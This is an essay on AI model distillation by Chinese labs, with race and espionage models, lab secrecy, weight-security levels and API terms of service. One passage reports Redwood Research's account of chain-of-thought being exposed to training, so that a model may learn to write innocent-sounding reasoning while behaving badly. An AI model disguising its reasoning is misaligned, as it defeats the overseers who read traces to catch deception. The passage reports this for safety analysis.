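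The 50% figure assumes that the leader's profit stops the day a copy appears. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models what happens to the leader after that. In one example, the copy has half the quality of the original and sells for a quarter of the price, and customers differ in how much they care about quality. The copy attracts 60% of potential customers, while the leader's share falls from 40% to 10% and its revenue falls to a quarter of what it was. The leader could bring its revenue back up to a little over 60% of the original level, before the cost of the launch, by distilling a small model of its own and pricing it slightly below the copy.

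If the ability can be sold for a year and the leader keeps a quarter of its monthly profit after the copy appears, delaying the copy from six months to nine raises the leader's total profit by 30%. If the leader keeps 60%, the gain is about 12.5%. The gain reaches its maximum of 50% only if the leader earns nothing after the copy appears. A smaller gain reduces both the temptation to rush and the money available for testing.

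### What espionage does to research

Studies of older kinds of spying suggest that being copied makes a leader do less research. Chen, Jungbauer and Lemus (2022), in *Eavesdropping and Innovation*, work out why. Their leading firm pursues an idea that may turn out to be impossible, and grows more doubtful the longer it goes without a breakthrough. It gives up once its confidence falls below

k ÷ (η × V)

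where k is the monthly cost of the research, η is the monthly chance of a breakthrough if the idea is sound, and V is what a breakthrough would be worth. Suppose the research costs $1 million a month and a sound idea has a 10% chance of working each month. A breakthrough is worth $50 million if the firm has it to itself and $25 million if a spy has it too. A firm with no fear of spies persists until its confidence drops to 20%. If it thinks a spy is as likely as not, V falls to $37.5 million and it gives up at about 27%. Long shots suffer most.

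Making copying harder should therefore encourage the leader to attempt more. But Chen and colleagues also found that a larger reward attracts more spying, which can cancel this effect. A leader with a nine-month advantage has a more valuable model to copy, so followers will pay more to get past its defences.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) looks for the effect in data on 164 publicly disclosed incidents of espionage, mostly to China's benefit. Within five years, revenue and research spending at the American firms were roughly 40% lower than otherwise expected. Firms where the spying failed showed no such fall, which is good evidence that the theft caused it. I expect a much smaller effect on a leading AI developer.

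The losses fell mainly on industries that, unlike AI, spend little on research and rely on established technology. A distiller also takes less than someone who steals a trade secret.

*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) is an unusually good study of espionage from the spy's side. It uses the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which recorded what its informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson matched 151,627 pieces of information to 16 sectors of the economy, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). They then compared the flow of information into each sector with the gap between West and East German productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital.

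A simple comparison could mislead, because the Stasi may have sent its informants wherever East German industry was already about to improve or was in the most trouble. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in the flow of information unrelated to a sector's own prospects.

The study found that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. (This matches the Association's figure of "about 15 percent" higher with espionage, since 1 ÷ 0.867 ≈ 1.15.) A fairly small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and the gain was larger in sectors already close to the West German level. Both findings resemble results from distillation experiments, in which a thousand well-chosen examples can produce most of the improvement and a stronger student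 model learns more.

Espionage also displaced East Germany's own research. More espionage led to significantly fewer patent applications, according to remarks by Meyersson that OODA Loop reproduces. "It's a way to keep up," he said, but not to become a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis says in the same piece that East Germany reverse-engineered IBM's 360 mainframe of the 1960s, but got stuck in the late 1970s and 1980s when it turned to advanced computing and tried to make its own memory chips.

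If AI followers behave similarly, a crackdown on copying takes away a useful shortcut but also gives them a reason to rebuild their own research. ByteDance's founder reportedly banned distillation for much the same reason. The East German case doesn't show how long rebuilding takes, because East Germany kept its spies until the state ceased to exist. Chinese AI labs may also have less to rebuild, since they do far more original work than the word "copier" implies.

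### When rivals can see each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how information affects safety in an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

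A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, races in which each team knows only its own, and races in which every team knows everyone's.

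With two teams and public capabilities, the answer takes a few lines. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its safety level s. To overtake, the follower must accept a safety level just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. The follower stays behind as long as

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e

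The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |

At the maximum enmity of 1, the same leads of 0.1 and 0.4 give safety levels of only 0.1 and 0.4.

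Making copying harder probably raises both Δ and e in the formula. It widens the lead, and it makes losing worse, because copying is one way for a loser to share in the winner's success. The leader therefore becomes more careful only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than enmity does. Suppose the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but if enmity rises to 0.9, the safety level falls to 0.33.

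Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information often raises the risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill counts for a lot (µ = 4), enmity 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Skill counts for little (µ = 0.5), enmity 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low. Such a team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when µ is large. If capabilities are public, two strong teams also take large risks when they see that they are close, which happens much more often than both teams being weak. In the second row, capability hardly matters and nearly every team is weak, so learning the true gap helps more, because it sometimes shows the leader that it can be careful and still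 win.

Some laboratory evidence suggests that people try harder when a race is close. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) paired people at random in simulated patent races and found that participants put in the most effort when they were tied.

### How decisive is a small lead?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. If one side's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

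1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive the race is. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

Races in which neither side knew any capabilities remained at least as safe as races with private information, in which each side knew only its own. Public information, which also shows each side its rival's capabilities, was riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In the main simulation, which assumes high enmity, the order switched at a decisiveness of m = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, cutting corners helps so little that both sides become much more careful once they can see each other's capabilities.

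Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, believing it was far behind, rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that rush, but it sped up the race to launch satellites. Sputnik showed the Americans that their rival really was slightly ahead, and they launched a satellite four months later, after a failed attempt.

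Monitoring could help an AI leader avoid overestimating a rival, as the United States did when it feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. Traffic showing that a rival still depends on the leader's answers would be a reason to doubt flattering scores on tests the rival chose, such as those DeepSeek reported for V4 Pro. But if the traffic showed that a rival was about to catch up, it would shock the leader as Sputnik shocked the United States.

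Today's AI market doesn't look very decisive, since several companies with models of different strength all have many customers. That favours the view that information reduces risk. People who expect AI to take over AI research might reasonably disagree, because a small lead could then grow quickly. Decisiveness can also change during a race. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission around 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Once the uncertainty shrank, the work became secret and rushed.

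### When firms can respond

The models so far let each side choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time and react to each other. Their conclusions about information are more favourable. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable of the two firms' AI systems is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

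If the risk is a constant λ, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a slower pace and both race
- between that and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are possible
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is possible, and racing regardless of circumstances no longer pays

The lower threshold is the growth the firms give up by slowing down together. The upper threshold is what one firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

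In the middle range, each firm holds back because cheating would make its rival start racing. That threat works only if the rival notices the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger head start. If the risk never rises above the upper threshold, the firms no longer hold back once the delay exceeds a certain length.

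So the same information that makes firms rush in Armstrong and colleagues' model sustains an agreement in Fudenberg and Koh's. The effect depends on whether the firms have agreed to slow down. Seeing each other's unreleased models makes such an agreement credible, but if the firms are already racing flat out, learning that a rival is close makes things worse.

The size of the leader's lead also affects what the leader can offer a follower. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, this bargain works only for some sizes of lead, so if a crackdown on copying widens the lead, it could make such a deal possible or rule it out.

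### When the watched side knows

A follower that expects its requests to be read will change what it sends. Solan and Yariv (1998), in *Games with Espionage*, studied games in which players can pay for imperfect information about each other's plans. In one example, a chain store faces a possible competitor and would like to threaten a price war. Because a price war would hurt the store too, the competitor normally ignores the threat and enters, and the store accepts this. If spying is cheap enough, some stores plan to fight, because the competitor may find out and stay away. Being spied on can therefore help the target by making its threats believable.

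In the version Solan and Yariv published in 2004, only one of the two players can spy, which is closer to an AI provider's position. The provider doesn't have to pay for the information, because it arrives with the customer's requests.

More often, the target will try to hide. In a model by Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), a spy that acts boldly on what it has learned reveals itself. Holding back makes the target less suspicious and more truthful, which increases the spy's temptation to act. Anthropic has acted boldly, with mass bans and two detailed public reports. If the model is a fair guide, Anthropic probably saw Chinese labs' work most clearly before those reports and will see it less clearly as the labs learn to keep sensitive work away from Claude.

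### Where the models fit badly

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With public capabilities, µ = 4 and enmity of 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 23% to 45%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

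The order of the teams matters more here than their number. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Several American companies are ahead of the best Chinese model. If an American leader's closest rival is another American company, delaying Chinese followers by three months doesn't change that lead, but it still raises the value of winning. Making copying harder could therefore easily make American labs rush more without making the leader more cautious.

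Monitoring API traffic lets the leader see part of a follower's work, while the follower sees only the leader's released models. None of Armstrong and colleagues' three conditions describes this situation, and Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms wait equally long to see each other's progress. Monitoring shortens only the leader's wait, so it would help the leader catch a follower breaking an agreement, but the follower would still have to trust that the leader was keeping to it.

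How the follower would react to being pushed back is uncertain too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that is far enough behind stops being a threat, and the leader can be completely safe. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. They risked only their own progress, though, and might have been more careful if a disaster had hurt everyone.

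Hostility may determine whether a larger gap between leader and follower raises or lowers the risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy risky technology, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower holds off deploying unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise related work by Stafford and colleagues as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Relations between the United States and China make the high-enmity case hard to dismiss.

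In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the winner builds its AI once and never has to earn money along the way. Real AI companies sell their current models to help pay for the next ones, and every sale gives copiers another chance. In the earlier example, a lab that holds a model back for three months of testing loses nothing to a pure copier, but it goes without the $100 million a month during that time. If another leading lab is selling in the meantime, the cautious lab may have less to spend on its next model.

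Sen and colleagues include sales, and in their model the copier is also a paying customer. They find that when the leader's price is low, raising it leads the copier to buy more training data, because it has to compete on quality. Above a certain price, raising it further leads the copier to buy less, because it can win customers by charging less than the leader. They also show that if detection is reliable, a large enough penalty stops distillation completely. The leader can then charge monopoly prices, so part of what it gains from a longer lead is paid by its customers.

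**Followers that publish weights.** Most race models assume that when a follower catches up, only that follower benefits. But when a follower publishes its model's weights, every other developer gets the model too, and the leader's advantage over all of them shrinks on the same day. How long the leader keeps its advantage therefore depends on the fastest follower willing to publish. If a crackdown means four followers need nine months to catch up instead of six, but a fifth still takes six and publishes, the leader keeps its advantage for about six months, not nine.

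Publication also means that the loser's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this in an extension where overall safety is a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels. In the earlier case, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the follower's is 0.4, so overall safety is 0.6 if both count equally. That figure assumes neither side reacts, but in the extension both tend to become less careful, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. A leader that spends its extra three months on testing makes its own model safer, but this doesn't reduce the risk from a published model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

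## What happens to secrecy and security inside the labs?

A leading developer can protect its lead by selling less of what its model can do. Every answer it sells may become a rival's training data, but a model that no customer can use brings in no revenue. Developers have four main options:

| Option | What a copier can collect | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| General release, reasoning shown | Answers and full reasoning traces | Little at first, but followers catch up soonest |
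| General release, reasoning hidden | Answers, summaries, grades, practice tasks | Some convenience for customers |
| Vetted customers only | Whatever gets past the vetting | Most sales |
| Internal use only | Nothing through the API | All sales of that model |

The big American developers choose the second option for most of their models. Showing the full reasoning makes more sense for a developer that trails them, publishes its weights anyway and has less to protect.

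Vetting customers costs so many sales that, as a defence against copying, it has to buy a lot of time. Suppose a model on general release earns $100 million a month until rivals match it after nine months, when the profit stops. If only vetted customers can use it, rivals need 18 months. The developer then comes out ahead only if the vetted customers pay more than $50 million a month, or half of what the general public would. The share they have to pay is

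months until rivals match the model on general release ÷ months until they match it under vetting

If rivals would get there just as fast without copying this model, the share is 100%, and vetting simply loses money.

A company can still benefit from a model it keeps entirely in-house. In a risk report, Anthropic said that its staff used Claude Mythos Preview heavily for coding, generating data and other agentic work while only certain customers had access. A withheld model can therefore help build the next one, or produce training data for the models the company does sell, while rivals learn nothing from it. Withholding a model becomes more tempting as AI gets better at AI research.

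### Why nobody seems to have copied Mythos

In its September report, Anthropic said that every distillation attack it had found targeted a model on general sale. It had seen no attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it supplies only to a short list of organisations. The main reason is probably that resellers can't open thousands of accounts for these models. A short list of customers is also far easier to monitor.

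But distillers seem to have left Claude Fable alone too, apart from Zhipu's failed attempt to copy its hacking skills, even though anyone could buy Fable by July. The other campaigns collected their data from the older Opus models. Fable was on sale for only part of the period, but the labs may also have ignored Mythos because Opus was good enough for their purposes.

Anthropic can also report only the attempts it recognises. A copier inside an approved organisation, or one using an approved customer's stolen login, would look like a customer with permission. Bloomberg reported in April that outsiders had reached Mythos Preview through an environment open to an Anthropic contractor, according to the blogger Kyars (2026). There is no sign that they were collecting training data.

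Anthropic restricted the model mainly to keep it from attackers, rather than to prevent copying. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given them previously unknown flaws in nearly all the world's important software. Anthropic therefore gave it to defenders first, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix the flaws. Within about five months, Zhipu had a model that could also build complete cyberattacks, apparently without any help from Mythos, so the 18 months in the example above look optimistic for hacking skills.

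### Do copiers turn to other routes?

Closing one route makes the others more attractive. Distillation is partly an example, since the Reuters review of Chinese documents, also carried by NDTV, found that China was using it to offset American limits on chips. A lab that can no longer copy through the API might put the same money into insiders, recruitment, suppliers or the theft of weights. There are well-documented cases involving the first three.

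The best-known insider is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026), he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips, networking and software in Google's AI data centres. He began in May 2022, while talking to a Chinese start-up about becoming its chief technology officer, and founded his own Chinese company in 2023. In a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, the company said it had experience with Google's computing platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it".

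A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret counts. The standard range was zero to six months, but the judge thought that was too low for what Ding had done, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding also has to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*.

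Ding is appealing the case, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Tighter API restrictions can't have caused this theft, because Ding had finished uploading the files by early May 2023 and the first public suspicions of distillation date from 2024. He also took designs for the machines that train models, which a distiller can't get by querying a model. A company that wants such designs has a reason to look for an insider however open the API is.

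The main recruitment case is between two American companies. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that former xAI employees had taken confidential information to their new jobs there. It had already sued one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026), she found no facts in the complaint suggesting that OpenAI had induced anyone to steal secrets or that the employees had used stolen secrets at OpenAI.

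xAI tried again and lost on 15 June. It had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. Lin reasoned that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and she did not let xAI amend its complaint a second time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

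The ruling makes recruitment look like a good fallback for a company that has lost access to a rival's API, though nothing in the dispute suggests that OpenAI hired these people because it couldn't access xAI's models. At least in this court, a company may hire a rival's engineer and ask about their old job. The engineer may also remember which experiments failed, which a finished model's answers rarely show.

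### Suppliers

Several labs often buy training material from the same data vendor, so one break-in can expose them all. The US advocacy group ARI (2025) warned in September 2025 that foreign competitors could use investments in such vendors to acquire the labs' trade secrets. Six months later, hackers broke into Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026).

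The group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports an alleged asking price of $1 million for a copy, which is less than Mercor pays its contractors in a day. Nobody has established publicly how much of the labs' own information the data included. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI kept working with the company and investigated.

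OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) records that Mercor faced at least seven class actions by late April. The suits concern the privacy and labour rights of its contractors, not the labs' secrets.

The hackers got in through LiteLLM, a widely used software package, after somebody published malicious versions that stayed online for about 40 minutes. They appear to have been criminals who caught whichever companies happened to download those versions. A rival lab could have bought the data afterwards, but there is no public evidence that one did.

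Chinese labs can also buy from the same vendors legally, which seems the most likely substitute for copying. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes a trade in ready-made environments for reinforcement learning. Chinese labs have reportedly bought the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI, because a product those labs use is known to work. An American lab may pay four or five times as much for an exclusive product, but the vendor can still build something similar for a Chinese customer and avoid the mistakes it made the first time.

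These products can considerably improve a model's performance. Mercor reported that training a Qwen model on 1,928 of its tasks raised the model's success rate on a separate test from 16% to 27%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The size of the trade is much less certain. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that figure covers all kinds of data labelling and came from two entrepreneurs, who attributed it to executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

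Mercor's chief executive confirmed that the company has Chinese clients but said they bring in less than 1% of its revenue, and he denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*).

This trade also predates the crackdown. According to EconoTimes, the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that environments from another vendor, Surge AI, played a major role in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, both released in autumn 2025. Demand may now be growing. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers as customers, two people told The Information (*Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*). If API restrictions are pushing money towards vendors, their sales to China should rise noticeably from late 2026.

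No public evidence links any of these cases to tighter APIs, and all of them began before providers stepped up their defences in September 2026. This is weak evidence about what is happening now, because new cases can take a long time to surface. Ding was still working at Google 19 months after his first upload, so an insider recruited this autumn might not come to light until 2028.

### Protecting the weights

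Monitoring API traffic doesn't stop the theft of weights, because a thief can copy files from the developer's internal systems and run the model on other machines without sending any requests through the API. The Center for a New American Security points out that protecting the weights doesn't stop distillation. A lab therefore has to pay for both defences.

The usual yardstick for the security of weights comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues set out five levels and defined each by the strongest attacker it would probably stop:

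| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

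SL3 is meant to stop an employee like Ding. Only SL5 would be enough against a government determined to get an American model. RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

The developers have mostly aimed for the middle of this scale. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger security alongside Claude Opus 4, designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers. It fell somewhat short of a full SL3 because it was not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that singled the company out. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that give serious help with hacking or weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. In August 2025 xAI said that its security was sufficient against motivated attackers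 without state backing. OpenAI used its own criteria instead of RAND's levels.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026 and treated the strongest protections as something no company could achieve alone. These are all the companies' own descriptions, and some are targets, so they don't show what a determined attacker would find.

One useful defence is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold a model, because the model's files are so large. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. If those machines can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 280 days to copy everything. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data in its 2025 measures. Because the lab monitors its own machines, this defence works equally well against hackers and employees.

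At most, API traffic might offer a hint. A provider could get suspicious if a rival that had copied heavily stopped sending queries while its models kept improving just as fast. But the rival might just have switched to Gemini or started buying training environments from a vendor.

### What outsiders can no longer check

Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers also hides it from independent researchers. Safety researchers read reasoning traces for signs that a model may deceive its users or break its instructions, and a summary shown in place of the full trace may leave those signs out.

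A mistake at Anthropic shows why outsiders might want to see a model's full reasoning traces. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how Anthropic exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. If training penalises reasoning that sounds bad, the model may learn to write innocent-sounding reasoning while still behaving badly. Redwood thinks the error significantly reduces confidence that the traces reveal the model's intentions. Outside researchers could look for signs of disguised reasoning if they had the full traces, but without them they have to rely on what Anthropic finds and chooses to publish.

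Researchers can still read everything that an open-weight model writes, so outside work on reasoning will probably concentrate on those models, and the most capable models will get less independent scrutiny.

The public may also be slower to find out what the best models can do. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic missed its own deadline. For some models used only internally, the safety policy then in force gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changed the company's earlier risk assessment. The post also argues that an early release to a small set of customers may have counted as a public deployment, which would have made the discussion due immediately. Whether or not that reading is right, only Anthropic knew when the internal use began, so nobody else could have noticed a missed deadline at the time.

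A company can restrict a model and still be fairly open about it. Anthropic published a long system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, with sections on hacking, outside testing, a staff survey and the ways the model falls short of Anthropic's researchers. Companies rarely disclose this much about a product they aren't selling. But Anthropic decided what went into the card, and most readers couldn't try the model themselves.

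Secrecy also makes it harder for governments to test models. Officials can download Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it without asking anyone. To test an American company's unreleased model, they first have to know it exists, and then they need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. Greater secrecy could therefore leave the US government better able to examine China's best published models than America's best unreleased ones.

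### The case for keeping abilities back

The main argument for secrecy is that a developer who withholds a model can still release it later, but can't recall it once others have copied and published it. In its February post, Anthropic warned that if distillers publish their models' weights, the copied abilities spread beyond any single government's control. The copies probably lack the original model's safeguards.

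Restricting access can also deal with dangers that filters can't. Anthropic's September report describes a researcher who used Claude to design new molecules from animal venoms. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the same work could produce paralysing agents. Anthropic's biological safety filter let the work through by design, because a filter can't reliably detect the user's intent. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. Vetting shows who the customer is and where they work, though it doesn't reveal their intent either.

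The benefit of withholding a model depends on what people do in the time before others have a similar one. The delay of about five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 helped little unless defenders used it to repair much of the important software. Secrecy about a biological ability may be more useful, because human bodies can't be patched like software and vaccines take longer to make than software updates.

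This case is much stronger for withholding dangerous skills than for hiding all reasoning. Hiding a harmless-looking trace, such as one of a geometry proof, would still do some good if Anthropic is right that copied reasoning also makes a student model better at biology and hacking. But independent researchers are losing access to the traces partly because of this claim, and Anthropic hasn't published its evidence for it.

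Providers could give the full traces only to vetted safety researchers. They would have to share a small number, since 1,000 well-chosen traces were enough to nearly double one model's score on competition maths. Many safety studies would need just a few hundred, and researchers could read them on the provider's own machines.

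## Where do developers draw the line between copying and competing?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers build products on their models' answers but forbid them to train a rival model. Moonshot and Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of covert distillation, have much the same rule for their own services, but DeepSeek lets customers distil its models.

The table compares the terms for hosted services, where the developer runs the model. The terms come from OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), DeepSeek's platform terms of January 2025, Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) for users in mainland China, and Zhipu's *Terms of Use* (2026) for its Z.ai platform.

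| Developer | What customers may not do | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Use answers to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | In-house models that sort or classify data; models tuned through OpenAI's own service |
| Anthropic | Build a competing product or service, or train competing models | Whatever Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Develop models that compete with services such as the Gemini API | None |
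| DeepSeek | No ban on competing models | Not needed; the terms name distillation as a permitted use |
| Moonshot | Develop or serve applications, products, services or models that may compete | Whatever Moonshot authorises |
| Zhipu | Develop, train or improve technology that competes directly or indirectly | None |

### What counts as competing

None of these clauses defines "compete". A general chatbot trained on Claude's answers clearly competes with Claude, but a legal research model or a university's experimental model might not.

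Anthropic gives the most guidance. Its *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for jobs such as sentiment analysis, summarising and search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. It also rules out using Claude's answers as "training targets", though a customer does this when it trains a sentiment classifier on labels that Claude wrote. Anthropic presumably means this ban to cover models that learn to write like Claude.

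OpenAI's exception covers models that classify or organise data, even if they compete with something OpenAI sells, but only if the customer doesn't distribute them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individual users, have no such exception and also forbid extracting answers automatically. Google has relaxed its rule for developers since March 2023, when its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) banned using the services to develop any machine-learning model.

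Anthropic's rule covers products as well as models. Read literally, it could apply to many of the Anthropic customers that make coding assistants, because Anthropic sells a coding assistant of its own, Claude Code. Anthropic also doesn't need to prove a breach to drop a customer, because its terms let it end a contract for convenience with 30 days' notice.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that customers own the answers they receive. Hartford, in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, argues that OpenAI's restriction therefore binds the customer and doesn't follow the data once the customer has shared it. If so, contracts offer little protection against the sale of transcripts. Anthropic forbids customers to support someone else's attempt to train a competitor, so a vendor that sells conversations for that purpose probably breaks its promise. A buyer who never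 signed up has made no promise to break. (That wouldn't fully clear SenseTime, which allegedly used Claude directly as well as buying transcripts.)

### Models anyone can download

Licences for downloadable weights are usually less restrictive. DeepSeek's licence FAQ allows distillation for any lawful purpose. Meta's Llama licence used to forbid training other models on Llama's answers, but since Llama 3.1 in July 2024 it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". MiniMax set a similar condition for one of its earlier models. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict training.

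Moonshot is trying to earn money from its weights without closing them. Its Kimi K3 licence requires any business that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over 12 months to get a separate agreement, as Willison noted. Nearly every cloud platform that resells models is over that limit, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, while companies and researchers who use K3 internally should still pay nothing.

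American companies can also use Kimi through the data platform Databricks, whose terms forbid using Kimi's answers to train or distil a competing model. The rules for the same family of models can therefore depend on where a customer gets it.

### Disputes between American developers

Anthropic has also cut off American companies, and it did not allege fake accounts in either of the two best-known cases. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the coding tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Nobody had accused Windsurf of training on Claude's answers, and the apparent reason was the expected sale to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Windsurf regained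 its access to Claude.

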